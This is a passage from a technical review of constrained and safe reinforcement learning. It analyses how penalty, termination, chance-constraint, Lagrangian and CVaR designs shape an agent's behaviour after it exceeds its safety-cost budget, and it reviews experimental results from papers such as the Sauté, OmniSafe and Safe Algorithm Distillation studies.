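If the designer subtracts a one-time penalty P when the robot exceeds its budget and otherwise leaves the reward alone, the robot has already incurred P after the bump. It cannot get P back, so the size of P does not affect how it finishes. The ordinary reward favours the fast finish, so the robot goes fast and adds five more units of safety cost.

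| Design | Five careful steps | Five fast steps | Incentive after depletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat penalty of 10 per step | −50 | −50 | None |
| Termination | No steps in training | No steps in training | None |
| Single charge P, already incurred | 5 | 15 | 2 more reward for each unit of cost |

A single charge therefore makes the robot reckless after the breach, whereas the flat penalty makes it indifferent. A single charge is also a weaker deterrent before the breach than termination. A robot that ignores the budget from the start earns 30 − P by going fast on all ten steps, so P must be more than 12 for the compliant plan to be better. Termination needed an r_e only slightly below −2, because it also takes away the reward from later steps.

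### Chance constraints after a breach

A chance constraint doesn't penalize further harm once an agent has broken the limit in an episode, because it counts failed episodes and not the harm in them. The solution method in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, for example, applies its multiplier only to the probability that the total harm reaches the limit.

Schmid and colleagues work out the best policy for a controller that minimises a task cost, such as fuel or distance, while staying within a safe region for the whole episode with a required probability. They add a bit to the state that is 1 until the first violation and 0 for the rest of the episode. The controller receives a reward of λ at the end if the bit is still 1, which is equivalent to charging it λ once for a violation. Once the bit is 0, λ no longer affects which policy is best, so the best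 policy is the one with the lowest task cost.

The single charge was tested on a simulated vehicle that has to stay close to a target point while avoiding a forbidden area. It was compared with an older method that charges λ for every step inside the area. Both policies had a 90% probability of staying out of the area for the entire run. When the vehicle did enter, the older method's policy left as quickly as possible, while the single-charge policy carried on through the area. The single-charge policy had the lower average task cost, 7,260 against 7,580.

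In a second example, the controller sets fishing effort over 100 time steps. The goal is to catch as much as possible while keeping at least a 75% probability that the stock stays above 13 units throughout. Below that level, the stock almost never recovers, even if fishing stops. The single-charge policy takes risks early and, if the stock falls too low, tries to catch what is left. The repeated-charge policy waits until near the end, when few charges remain, and then fishes the stock to collapse. With both policies at 75% safety, the single charge gave the larger catch, 130 units against 122.

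More training would not correct this behaviour, because Schmid and colleagues show that their dynamic programming method, which works backwards from the end of the episode, already finds the optimum for the chance constraint (up to the approximation needed for continuous states). They call such policies potentially "controversial" and conclude that the formulation suits tasks that restart many times and whose constraints "become redundant once they are violated".

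The constraint can even make deliberate failure part of the optimal solution. A follow-up paper, *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of a delivery robot that must reach its target safely with a probability of 60% while moving as little as possible. Under the standard solution, the robot often fails near the starting point and compensates by taking a long, safe route on the other runs. In the simplest layout, failed runs used 0.96 units of movement on average and successful runs used 16.38.

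Their remedy is to minimise the task cost of safe runs only. The robot then gains nothing by giving up, and the remaining failures come from risky manoeuvres close to obstacles. In a layout with a narrow gap as a shortcut, the average movement on successful runs fell from 16.23 to 14.31 units. They also had to exclude some very high-cost safe runs from the objective, because the robot could otherwise have improved its score by making those runs unsafe, which is another version of the incentive to end an episode.

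Excluding unsafe runs from the objective removes the reward for recklessness, but it also makes the agent indifferent to what happens after a run becomes unsafe. Schmid and colleagues intend the exclusion for irreversible failures, such as a plane crash, after which the airline doesn't care how much fuel the plane saved. They contrast these with reversible failures, such as an office that gets too warm in summer but can cool down again. The robot that bumped into somebody with five steps to go is more like the office, because it can still keep further harm low.

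## Lagrangian methods and the price they put on cost after an overspend

Like the single charge, a Lagrangian method leaves the ordinary reward in place after the budget runs out. But it penalizes the agent for every unit of safety cost throughout the episode, so whether the robot finishes its last five steps carefully depends on the size of the penalty per unit.

### How training sets the price

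The method folds a limit on average cost into a single objective. If J(π) is the average reward per episode under a policy π, and J_C(π) is the average safety cost, the agent maximises

J(π) − λ × (J_C(π) − d),

where d is the budget and λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is zero or more. Training alternates between improving the policy for the current λ and adjusting λ:

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (average cost − d)).

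Here η is a step size, and the average comes from a recent batch of episodes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a learned price of constraint violation, which rises while cost is above the budget and can fall once the policy is comfortably safe.

For any given λ, the agent faces an ordinary MDP with a reward of r − λc at each step, where r is the original reward and c the safety cost. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) points out that any standard algorithm can then solve it. A common choice is PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which changes the policy in small steps towards actions that turn out better than the policy's average. PPO-Lagrangian needs only a small change to the code to subtract λ times each action's extra safety cost before making these updates.

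In the robot example, a fast step is worth 3 − λ and a careful step is worth 1. If λ is below 2, the robot does best by going fast on all ten steps. This incurs 10 units of cost, which exceeds the budget of 4, so λ rises. If λ is above 2, the robot does best by being careful on every step. This incurs no cost, so λ falls. Training therefore pushes λ towards 2. At exactly 2, every plan has the same objective value, 18, which is also the reward of the best plan within the budget. This agrees with an earlier proof, which Calvo-Fullana and colleagues rely on, that the best Lagrangian value at the right multiplier equals the best reward under the average constraint.

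### Why running out of budget changes nothing

Take one episode, stop it at step t, and leave out discounting. Since d minus the cost so far is the remaining budget z, the objective splits into three parts:

reward so far + λz + the sum of (r − λc) over the remaining steps.

The agent can no longer affect the first two parts. The third does not contain z, so the best action is the same whether z is 2, −1 or −100. For the robot with five steps to go, the careful finish adds 5 and the fast finish adds 15 − 5λ:

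| λ | Careful finish | Fast finish | Better choice, whatever z is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 10 | Fast |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | Neither |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | Careful |

*On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) proves a more general version for long-run averages. If a policy and a multiplier meet the paper's conditions for optimality from the starting state, the same Bellman equation holds with the same multiplier at every state the policy can reach.

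An agent under a fixed λ is therefore always penalized for further cost, even after an overspend. Its indifference at λ = 2 is also narrower than under a flat penalty. The robot is indifferent between fast and careful steps because the extra reward exactly offsets the penalty for the extra harm. If it rammed a shelf for no extra reward, at a cost of 1, it would lose 2, whether before or after the overspend.

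By the same algebra, the agent doesn't become more careful as its budget runs low. Sootla and colleagues remark that an agent's actions should intuitively depend on the safety constraint in some way, yet the usual Lagrangian policy takes only the state as input.

If reward and cost have the same discount factor, the factor cancels and the price stays at λ. If the factors differ, the effective price at step t is λ × (γ_l/γ_r)^t, where γ_l applies to cost and γ_r to reward, so it depends on the time but still not on z. With γ_r at 0.99 and undiscounted cost, the price after 100 steps is about 2.7 times λ. *Constrained Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Rewards* proves that if a problem with several discount factors has a feasible policy, it has an optimal policy that depends only on the state and the time, and from some step onwards only on the state.

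### Episodes that the average can absorb

The worry still applies in a weaker form, because a limit on average cost lets the agent offset bad episodes with good ones. Suppose the robot has 2 units of expected cost left to spend, and there is a 10% chance of a bump that costs 3. The possible bump uses 0.3 of the 2 units on average. The robot can plan to spend nothing after a bump and about 1.89 units on average if there is none, or it can plan to spend 5 units after a bump, by going fast all the way, and about 1.33 otherwise. Both plans use exactly 2 units on average, and each unit the robot chooses to spend earns 2 extra reward in either case. The plans are therefore equally good, and the constraint allows the robot to plan in advance to be reckless after a bump.

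When a constraint limits only expected cost, exceeding the limit in some runs can be strictly better than staying within it, if doing so earns more reward. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2023) gives an example in which an agent that cannot fully observe its state has an expected-cost limit of 5. In half of all runs, the agent reaches a point where it has incurred no cost and could still finish within the limit. The optimal policy then chooses an action with a cost of 8 because it brings more reward, so the other half of the runs must average no more than 2. The paper calls this "stochastic self-destruction" and notes that an agent that planned again from that point, with the same limit of 5, would choose the safer action.

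When a constraint limits only the average cost, an agent can overspend more in a situation the rarer that situation is. Chong and colleagues give the example of a lottery player who wants to be broke no more than 30% of the time on average. Without a win, sensible choices keep this to 20%, which is 10 percentage points under the limit. If the chance of winning is below 1 in 11, that margin is enough to offset any amount of time a winner spends broke, and the optimal policy is for a winner to squander the money.

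An accident can have the same role as the lottery win. If 99% of the robot's episodes have a cost of 3.9 units and the other 1% involve a bump, the bump episodes can each have a cost of up to 13.9 units without pushing the average above 4. The fast finish, at 10 units, is well within that limit.

### A price that is too low, or too late

The robot is careful after an overspend only if λ is higher than the reward it can earn per unit of harm. Training adjusts λ to bring average harm down to the budget, not to control what the robot does after an overspend. If the average is already below the budget, λ falls to zero. Suppose the budget were 12. Ten fast steps would fit within it, so λ would fall to zero, but an occasional bump would still take the total to 13. After such an overspend, the robot would earn a reward of 2 for each further unit of harm and lose nothing, as it does after a single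 charge.

An accident can also make speed more valuable. If the bump has made the robot late and fast steps now earn 6 instead of 3, each unit of harm brings 5 extra reward, so a λ of 3, which was enough before the accident, is now too low. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the related criticism that a single multiplier suits a limit on an episode's total cost, but a separate limit for every state would in theory need a separate multiplier for each. The paper proposes a network to supply these multipliers.

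λ adjusts too late to help within the episode. Suppose λ is 1.5, each batch has 100 episodes, and η is 0.1. If the robot finishes one episode fast instead of carefully, it adds 5 units of cost, which raises the batch average by 0.05 and λ by 0.005. This very slightly increases the penalty on cost in later episodes, but the episode with the accident is already over. After training, designers usually deploy the policy alone, so λ no longer adjusts at all.

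The multiplier λ may also never settle on one value during training. An agent that fully adapts to each λ goes fast on every step when λ is just below 2 and on none when it is just above, so neither policy spends 4 units. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues show the same pattern in a small task where the agent must divide its time between three places. They trained an agent for 400,000 runs with a standard method that updates the policy and multiplier together. The multiplier passed the critical value at about run 382,000, but the policy did not switch until about run 390,000. They conclude that, in general, one cannot stop training at an arbitrary point and expect a nearly optimal policy. What the robot does after an overspend could therefore depend on when its training stopped.

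Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe the extreme case as a bang-bang response. With the policy held fixed, the exact solution to the inner problem sets the multiplier to zero if the policy meets the limit and makes it as large as possible if it does not. They say that the plain Lagrangian method and versions that add a bonus for random behaviour both respond this way, and they propose an update that avoids it.

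An earlier remedy comes from control engineering. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, observe that the usual update to the Lagrange multiplier works like integral control, which reacts to the sum of past errors and tends to overshoot and oscillate. Their PID method adds a proportional term, which reacts to the current excess of cost over budget, and a derivative term, which reacts to how quickly cost is changing.

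The improvement depends on tuning. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) varied the strength of the derivative term on two simulated driving tasks. On CarPush, average cost was 35 at a strength of 1 and 121 at 0.001. On CarButton, it was 114 at a strength of 1, 68 at 0.1 and 90 at 0.01.

PID control changes how training updates λ but, as *CSPO* (2026) explains, does not change the Lagrangian objective. The method does divide the objective by 1 + λ to keep training stable when λ is large, but this scales reward and cost equally. The robot still switches from fast to careful at λ = 2, regardless of its remaining budget.

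### Whether past cost should count

Work on time consistency gives reasons to think it isn't a defect that a Lagrangian agent ignores the harm it has already done. A plan is time-consistent if it remains optimal when the decision maker solves the problem again from any later point the plan leads to. Optimal plans for ordinary MDPs have this property, known as Bellman's principle. Haviv (1996) showed in *On constrained Markov decision processes* that the property can fail when expected cost is limited.

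Chong and colleagues reproduce his example, in which a system may spend no more than 12.5% of its time in bad states, on average. It has an even chance of entering a region with no reward, where it spends 20% of its time in bad states, or of reaching a point where the decision maker has two options. One pays $10 a step, and the other pays $20 but puts the system in bad states 10% of the time. Anyone who started at that point would take the $20 option, since 10% is within the limit. From the true starting point, however, the $20 option brings the average to 15%, so the decision maker must take the $10 option even though the system has already avoided the worse region.

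Chong and colleagues first defend the $10 option by showing that the policy is still optimal at the point of choice if the limit there is 5% instead of 12.5%, because the other branch has used up the rest of the allowance. They doubt that Haviv would accept this, since he objected to limits that shift with events elsewhere. He preferred sample-path constraints, which must hold with probability one in every run. But no policy can satisfy such a constraint in his own example, because half of all runs enter the 20% region whatever the decision maker does. Chong and colleagues eventually argue that constraints should apply only to the consequences of decisions, and so should exclude the region the decision maker cannot avoid.

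On that view, the robot's objective after the bump should depend on the harm it can still cause or avoid. A fixed λ meets this requirement because the cost already incurred doesn't change the objective. Other episodes still influence the robot, though, because training sets λ from their average cost. If that average is low, λ is low too, and the robot has less reason to be careful after a bump.

Haviv's sample-path constraint also differs from an episode budget because it limits a long-run frequency, on which any finite stretch of past harm eventually has no effect. In a ten-step episode, harm at step five counts against the budget until the end.

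Carrying the past forward can also create strange incentives. *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (Chow and Pavone, 2015) gives an example in which a decision maker must keep the variance of total cost within a limit. The first stage costs 0 or 10 with equal probability. One policy then adds 10 in both cases, for a total of 10 or 20 and a variance of 25. If the limit is below 25, the decision maker has to use a policy that adds 20 after a first-stage cost of 0 and 10 after a first-stage cost of 10, so that the total is always 20. After a lucky first stage, the decision maker deliberately incurs an extra 10 units of cost to match the unlucky outcome.

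Chow and Pavone restore consistency by making the remaining allowance part of the state. Unlike with z, the planner divides this allowance among the possible next states in advance, as the robot did when it planned for the bump. The planner can never give a state an allowance below the lowest risk that any policy could achieve from there. The agent can therefore always meet its limit, though the planner may have set a generous one.

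*Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2026) limits the expected future cost from each state the agent reaches, regardless of the cost already incurred. If that limit were 2 with five steps to go, the robot could plan no more than two fast steps on average, whether or not it had already had a bump. After a bump, its total cost for the episode could reach 7, above the original budget of 4, but it could not plan to go fast for all five remaining steps.

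Which approach is right depends on the kind of harm. A pedestrian hit on step eight is hurt just as badly whether or not the robot hit someone else on step five, so the earlier collision is no reason to change the price. Joint wear and radiation exposure can be different, because each further unit may do more damage than the last. In both cases, further harm should still carry a price.

### Showing a Lagrangian agent its remaining budget

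In the Simmer paper, Sootla and colleagues also tested Lagrangian agents that observe z and keep the average constraint and the ordinary reward. They argue that the optimal policy must depend on z, using the example of the green and blue routes, whose exits cost 1 and 3 units.

That is correct if the limit applies to each episode. Under a fixed λ, the penalty is 3λ for the blue exit and λ for the green exit, whichever route the robot took. If nothing else differs, the same exit is best for both robots, and z does not affect the choice.

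Observing z still seems to have helped. On a pendulum task, Sootla and colleagues found that PPO-Lagrangian with z kept average cost within the budget almost throughout training, while the version without z had trouble converging at the same settings. They attribute this to sparse costs, since an agent without z learns of a violation only after the episode, while an agent with z can always see how close it is to one. This can't be the whole explanation, because a Lagrangian agent is already penalized λ per unit of cost at the step where it incurs the cost.

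Ties between policies may be part of the answer. At λ = 2, every policy has the same value for the robot, but some policies' costs vary much more between episodes. Without z or a clock, the robot can average 4 units by going fast with 40% probability at each step, but its cost then exceeds 4 in about 37% of episodes, even with no accidents. With z, it can go fast until the budget is gone and carefully after that, so its cost is exactly 4 in every episode. This makes the average cost of a batch, and therefore the updates to λ, much less noisy. In tasks where the agent observes only part of its surroundings, z may also carry useful information about where the agent has been.

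None of this increases the penalty for harm after an overspend. An agent that observes z can learn to be careful when z is negative, but it can equally learn to be reckless then and careful the rest of the time. At λ = 2 both policies have the same value, so the objective does not favor the one that is careful after an overspend.

### A price that rises during the episode

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues make the multiplier λ part of the state. They motivate this with a monitoring task in which an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions, and otherwise as much as possible in a third place that links them. No fixed pair of multipliers produces this behaviour. If both are below 1, the agent neglects at least one region. If one is above 1 and larger than the other, the agent stays in that region permanently. If both equal 1, every policy is optimal, including the right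 one, and the agent cannot identify it.

Their method, A-CRL, has two phases:

1. During training, the algorithm draws λ at random and the agent learns the best policy for each value, so the finished policy takes both the state and λ as inputs.
2. During use, λ starts at zero and keeps changing. After every T₀ steps, it rises if the agent has fallen short of its requirements and falls if it has exceeded them.

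The agent switches between policies as the multiplier λ changes. Together the policies meet the requirements, though none does alone. As long as λ stays above zero, it is proportional to the accumulated shortfall and so serves as a record of it.

When the constraint limits safety cost instead of setting time requirements, the memory records overspending. Suppose the robot's allowance is 0.4 units per step (4 units over ten steps), λ updates after every step, and η is 1. If λ is 2.1 just before the bump, the 3 units of cost, less the 0.4 allowance, raise it to 4.7. Each careful step then lowers λ by 0.4, so it takes seven careful steps to fall below 2. Only five steps remain in the episode, so the robot is careful in all of them.

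This is nearly the opposite of what happens under a flat penalty, because a larger overspend leads to a longer period of caution. However, the effect depends on the settings. With η at 0.1 and λ at 1.5 before the bump, λ rises only to 1.76 and the robot finishes fast. If T₀ is ten steps, λ does not change until the episode is over. A long careful stretch can also bring λ down to zero, and the robot then has no incentive to slow down. λ cannot go below zero, which limits how much credit the robot can build up by being careful.

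A-CRL holds λ fixed within each training run, so the robot never learns that a collision now will increase the penalty for later collisions. It responds only to the current value of λ.

Sootla and colleagues consider the construction unnecessarily complicated, since a designer can track the accumulated cost directly. They add that λ is a less intuitive warning signal than z, and question whether the algorithm trains a policy that meets the constraint almost surely. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that their runs satisfy the requirements with probability one, assuming among other things that some policy satisfies them by some margin. But the proof concerns averages over unlimited time, so it does not cover the total for a ten-step episode. All 100 runs in their larger experiment met the requirements, but each lasted 200,000 steps.

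### A higher price in the worst episodes

*Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* combines a Lagrange multiplier with the CVaR constraint, the limit on average cost in the worst episodes. As Sootla and colleagues describe the method, the agent observes a counter x that starts at a threshold ν and falls with each unit of safety cost. When the episode ends, the agent incurs a charge of

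λ × max(0, −x) / (1 − α),

where 1 − α is the share of episodes in the tail. Cost up to ν is free, and each unit beyond it costs λ/(1 − α). With λ at 0.2 and a tail of 5%, the price above the threshold is 4. If 5% of episodes go past the threshold, a price of 4 in those episodes comes to 0.2 per episode on average for each unit.

The algorithm adjusts ν during training, and ν need not equal the budget d. The constraint requires ν plus a nonnegative term to be at most d, so ν cannot exceed d for any policy that meets the constraint. Without discounting, an agent that has spent more than d under such a policy has therefore also passed ν, and each further unit of cost is penalized at the full rate of λ/(1 − α).

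A price of 4 exceeds the 2 the robot earns from a fast step. If ν is 4, the robot can incur up to 4 units of cost without penalty, and it is careful after the bump. With a 5% tail, any λ above 0.1 raises the price above 2. This design is the only one so far that reserves its highest price for agents already having a bad episode. It can still fail if the constraint is slack, because λ then falls to zero, as it does under an average constraint.

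The agent also has to observe x to respond properly. In their comparison, Sootla and colleagues used a simpler version that only replaces the estimate of average cost with an estimate of CVaR. The penalty per unit of cost then depends on how much cost the agent has accumulated, but its policy does not receive that information.

### The price of one more unit

The table compares the designs for the robot with five steps to go, assuming no discounting and no further accidents. "Before" includes later reward that the robot loses because it has less budget left. For the single penalty, P is large enough to make staying within budget worthwhile, and r_e is the reward on termination. The CVaR row assumes a threshold ν of 4.

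| Design | Marginal price before depletion | Marginal price after depletion | Does ordinary reward continue? | Preferred finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat penalty of 10 per step | 2, then 55 for the unit that breaks the budget | 0 | No | None |
| Termination | 2, then 5 − r_e for the unit that breaks the budget | No steps in training | No | Not learned |
| One-off penalty P | 2, then P − 10 for the unit that breaks the budget | 0 | Yes | Fast |
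| Fixed λ | λ | λ | Yes | Careful if λ is above 2, fast if below |
| λ as a state variable | Current λ | Current λ, which the overspend has raised | Yes | Careful while λ is above 2 |
| CVaR, λ = 0.2, 5% tail | 2, all of it lost later reward | 4 | Yes | Careful |

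## What trained agents do after overspending

The table shows what each objective rewards, but a trained agent only approximates the best policy for its objective. Under a flat penalty, all policies score equally once the budget runs out, so the robot's behavior in its last five steps depends on details of the learning algorithm.

### Training without a signal

Algorithms such as PPO estimate how much better each action is than the policy's average. This difference is called the advantage,

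A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

where Q(s, a) is the expected return after action a in state s, and V(s) is the average of Q over the actions the policy takes there. After depletion, Q is the same for every action, so every advantage is zero. These states contribute nothing to the policy gradient, which is the direction in which training moves the policy.

However, the algorithm has to estimate V, using a second neural network called the critic. Suppose the penalty is 10 per step and the critic, which cannot observe the time, predicts a return of −35 for every over-budget state. With five steps left, the true return is −50, so whatever the robot did looks 15 worse than expected. With two steps left, the true return is −20, so whatever it did looks 15 better than expected. Neither error is related to harm. Such errors cancel out over enough episodes, but if a few unlucky batches push the robot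 towards fast steps, no later signal pushes it back.

Some critic errors could make the agent more cautious. The true value drops sharply when z falls below zero and stays flat below that. A network that fits this drop with a smooth curve will wrongly rate a small overspend as better than a large one, so the agent may learn to avoid further cost. More data from over-budget states would flatten the curve there and remove this incentive.

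Behaviour learned in states with some budget left could also make the agent cautious after it overspends, since training strongly rewards careful steps at z = 0. But the policy network has other inputs besides z. After a bump, the robot is standing among people, and if it has rarely been in a crowd with little budget left, its behaviour at z = 0 on an empty street is a poor guide to what it will do.

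Some algorithms add an entropy bonus, which rewards unpredictable behaviour. Soft actor-critic (SAC), one of the algorithms that Sootla and colleagues combined with Sauté, trades this bonus off against return. When all actions have the same return, the best policy maximises the bonus by choosing uniformly at random. On average, our robot would take half of its last five steps fast and incur 2.5 more units of cost, compared with none if it finished carefully and 5 if it finished fast. Random actions could be much more harmful for a car on a motorway, and nearly harmless for a robot in an empty room.

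Indifference therefore doesn't predict whether agents will be cautious or reckless after their safety budget runs out. If anything, it predicts that agents trained the same way from different random seeds will differ more after that point than before.

### The Sauté experiments

Sootla and colleagues trained each agent from five random seeds and tested most of them on 100 episodes per seed. They recorded the total safety cost of each episode but did not separate the cost before the budget ran out from the cost after.

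In the simplest task, the agent swings a hanging pendulum upright with a budget of 30. It incurs cost whenever the pole is between 25 degrees on one side of upright and 75 degrees on the other. The cost peaks at 1 per step in the middle of that range and is 0.5 when the pole is upright, so the agent cannot do the task without spending budget. After 300 epochs (rounds of data collection and updating), the Sauté versions of PPO, SAC and TRPO (a close relative of PPO) stayed within budget in every test. The Lagrangian versions did not, and neither did constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which restricts each policy update to keep the average cost within the limit.

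The paper describes the Sauté policies as safe with probability one. Five hundred tests without a violation only rule out a violation rate above about 0.6% at 95% confidence, and that calculation treats the tests as independent although they come from five policies. Since no test episode went over budget, the results also don't show what the agents would do after overspending.

In the second task, balancing a double pendulum with a budget of 40, Lagrangian TRPO and CPO met the limit on average by prioritizing the task from some starting positions and safety from others. Both reward and cost therefore varied widely. The average constraint allowed some of their episodes to resemble those of an agent trained without any constraint. The environment is deterministic once an episode starts, so bad luck during the episode does not explain the variation.

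Sootla and colleagues then removed parts of Sauté TRPO. An agent that observed z but kept its ordinary reward after depletion behaved much like the unconstrained one on the double pendulum. Showing an agent that it is over budget evidently does little if nothing in its training makes the information matter. An agent with the penalty but without z spent much less of its budget and did the task worse, presumably because it could not tell when it was close to the limit. On the swing-up task, leaving out z did much less damage, because all test episodes started from nearly the same position and used up budget on nearly the same schedule. (The paper's text and figure caption disagree on which plot belongs to which pendulum, but this explanation fits the assignment given here.)

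Some evidence suggests that behaviour carries over to budgets the agent never had in training. Agents trained with a budget of 60 performed about as well on budgets of 40 and 80 as agents trained for those budgets, although a few episodes went over the limit. With a budget of 80, these agents start with more left than they ever had in training. Agents trained on randomly drawn budgets stayed within the limit more reliably. These results all concern positive values of z, where training does reward good behaviour at nearby values.

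### Varying the size of the penalty

If the penalty n drove behaviour after depletion, changing it should change how far agents overspend. Sootla and colleagues tried six values on the double pendulum, with 600 epochs of training each:

| Penalty n | Mean reward | Mean safety cost | 95th percentile of safety cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74.9 | 37.6 | 39.7 |
| 10 | 71.7 | 38.4 | 39.5 |
| 100 | 79.3 | 37.7 | 39.7 |
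| 1,000 | 84.0 | 38.2 | 39.4 |
| 10,000 | 79.0 | 38.1 | 39.5 |
| 100,000 | 76.4 | 37.9 | 39.5 |

Raising the penalty n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of outlying episodes with a high safety cost, but raising it to 10,000 or more produced more of them again. Sootla and colleagues attribute their return to numerical problems, because penalties that large far exceed the ordinary task costs. At every setting, at least 95% of episodes stayed within the budget of 40. The percentiles do not show how far the remaining episodes exceeded it.

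Even with n set to 0, where an agent stops earning reward after exceeding the budget but receives no other penalty, agents overspent in fewer than 5% of tests. The task may explain this. Each step with the pole upright earns a reward of about 1 and uses 0.5 of the budget, so a budget of 40 lasts about 80 steps, which matches the rewards in the table. In the standard version of the environment, the episode ends when the pole falls. The agents probably balanced the pole for about 80 steps and then let it drop.

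Balancing a double pendulum takes skill, and an agent with little reward left to gain has little reason to keep doing it. When it stops trying, the pole falls and the cost stops. If n is above zero, an over-budget agent even has a reason to drop the pole, because that ends the penalties. Indifference looks safe in this task because the harm ends when the agent stops trying. It could be dangerous when driving a car at speed, because the car can still do harm after the driver stops controlling it.

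### Rare episodes in Safety Gym

Sootla and colleagues also tested a robot arm and two driving robots. With a budget of 10, the 99th percentile of the arm's safety cost was 9.1 under Sauté TRPO, 14.9 under Lagrangian TRPO and 10.9 under its PID version. They report that none of the Lagrangian methods converged on the arm task.

The driving robots, Point and Car, had to reach a goal near a large unsafe region. Each step inside the region added one unit of cost, and the budget was 20. In data gathered during training, the 99th percentile of cost under Sauté was zero for both robots, while the mean was 0.19 for Point and 0.22 for Car. Since at most 1% of episodes had any cost, those episodes must have averaged at least 19 units for Point and at least 22 for Car, which is over the budget.

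That could mean that the robot stopped avoiding penalties once the budget was gone. It may also have been deep inside the region already, with no quick way out, or have driven straight through because reaching the goal ends the penalties. The totals can't distinguish these explanations, but they do show that the mean cost can be close to zero even when some overspends are large.

Lagrangian TRPO, which constrains average cost, had a mean cost of 19.2 for Point, but a tenth of its episodes had costs of 52 or more. Sootla and colleagues had set the budget to roughly the mean cost of an unconstrained agent, which was 16.2 for Point and 19.9 for Car. An average limit of 20 therefore required no change in behaviour. The high costs are better evidence of how loose this limit was than of how such agents behave when the constraint binds.

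### Violations early in training

Agents overspend most while they are still learning. In the Simmer experiments on the swing-up task, agents trained with Sauté's penalty and a changing budget broke the limit in an initial burst of episodes and only occasionally after that. Smaller starting budgets usually gave smaller bursts. Sootla and colleagues suspect that a policy quickly learns which actions are extremely unsafe under a tight budget, and they consider some burst inevitable for an agent that begins with no knowledge of its environment.

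The environment does not reset after a violation, so training continues in over-budget states. Most of an agent's over-budget experience probably comes from early in training, when its policy is still close to random. The agent learns from the penalty to avoid going over budget again, but it learns nothing about how to act once it is over.

In six Safety Gym tasks with an average limit of 25, Simmer lowered the cost per training step by 22% to 30% compared with a PID Lagrangian method. Simmer raised its budget from 10 to 25 in steps of 5, and those four budgets average 17.5, which is 30% below 25. The reduction in cost is about what the lower budgets would produce, so it does not suggest that agents became more careful after they overspent.

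### An independent benchmark

In *OmniSafe*, Ji, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested their own implementations of these methods with a cost limit of 25 units per episode. Sauté PPO averaged between 16 and 18 units, with little spread, in four running tasks where agents incur cost by exceeding a speed threshold. An agent in these tasks can stop incurring cost at any time by slowing down.

Sauté PPO did much worse in CarButton1, a task where a car has to press buttons while avoiding hazards. It averaged 51.9 units, more than twice the limit of 25, so at least 26.9 of those units were beyond the budget. Its average reward was below zero. These agents therefore kept doing harm after their budget ran out, and they did not get the task done.

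Even so, the Sauté agents accumulated far less cost than ordinary PPO, which averaged 374 units in the same task. That is about 0.37 per step over a 1,000-step episode, so an agent that reverted to ordinary PPO's behaviour when its budget ran out would add 27 units in only about 72 steps. Either the Sauté agents usually ran out of budget very late, or they remained much more restrained than ordinary PPO afterwards. Lagrangian PPO had a similar mean of 55.5 but a standard deviation of 90, against 28 for Sauté PPO. The Lagrangian penalty on further cost did not produce a lower mean total here, though the variation makes the two means hard to rank.

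We can learn even less from the benchmark about early termination. Ji and colleagues note that some of the early-terminated agents have a cost of exactly 25.00 because their episodes stop at the limit. A test that stops there can't show whether an agent would tend to do further harm.

### How often and by how much

A violation rate counts the episodes that go over budget, while the excess cost measures how far they go. The two are related by

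mean excess = (share of episodes over budget) × (mean overspend in those episodes).

Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, measured both sides of this equation and found that methods can rank differently on each. They study in-context learning, in which a network's weights stay fixed after training and the agent adapts to a new task from its own history of actions, rewards and costs.

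Kwon and colleagues mainly compared two methods. Safe Algorithm Distillation (Safe AD) trains a network to imitate a teacher that searches for the hidden task and then carries it out within the remaining budget. The network receives the remaining budget as an input at every step. A-Lag uses the same kind of network but also predicts the immediate cost of each action and makes costly actions less likely. A Lagrange multiplier sets the strength of this correction. It rises after an episode that went over budget, falls after one that stayed under, and does not change within an episode. They also tested a version of CDT, an earlier imitation method, that receives the budget in a prefix to its input instead of an updated figure at each step.

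The two tasks where the measures disagree involve simulated running robots, Ant and HalfCheetah, with a hidden speed limit. Each episode lasts up to 200 steps and has a budget between 0 and 15. The third column below divides the mean excess by the violation rate:

| Task and method | Episodes over budget | Mean overspend in those episodes | Mean excess over all episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, Safe AD | 35.6% | 6 | 2.2 |
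| Ant, A-Lag | 18.4% | 12 | 2.2 |
| Ant, CDT | 36.4% | 111 | 40.5 |
| HalfCheetah, Safe AD | 12.3% | 20 | 2.5 |
| HalfCheetah, A-Lag | 15.8% | 13 | 2.0 |
| HalfCheetah, CDT | 23.9% | 85 | 20.2 |

In Ant, A-Lag overspends half as often as Safe AD but by twice as much each time, so the mean overspend is nearly the same. In HalfCheetah, Safe AD overspends less often but by more. In the other three tasks, a grid world and two navigation tasks, A-Lag is lower on both frequency and mean overspend, though only barely in one task. The choice of measure can matter a great deal, since Safe AD and CDT exceed the budget in almost the same share of Ant episodes, but CDT's mean overspend is about 18 times as large.

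All of these agents learned from the teacher's actions, not from a flat penalty, and the teacher followed rules for what to do once the budget ran out. In the navigation tasks, it left any area known to incur cost and then stood still. In the running tasks, it returned to a speed that had incurred no cost. The teacher overspent in 7% to 13% of Ant episodes and 12% to 26% of HalfCheetah episodes, so the network had examples of what to do after overspending. The network's budget input stops at zero, so it is the same for an overspend of 1 as for an overspend of 50, but the network can also read past costs from its history.

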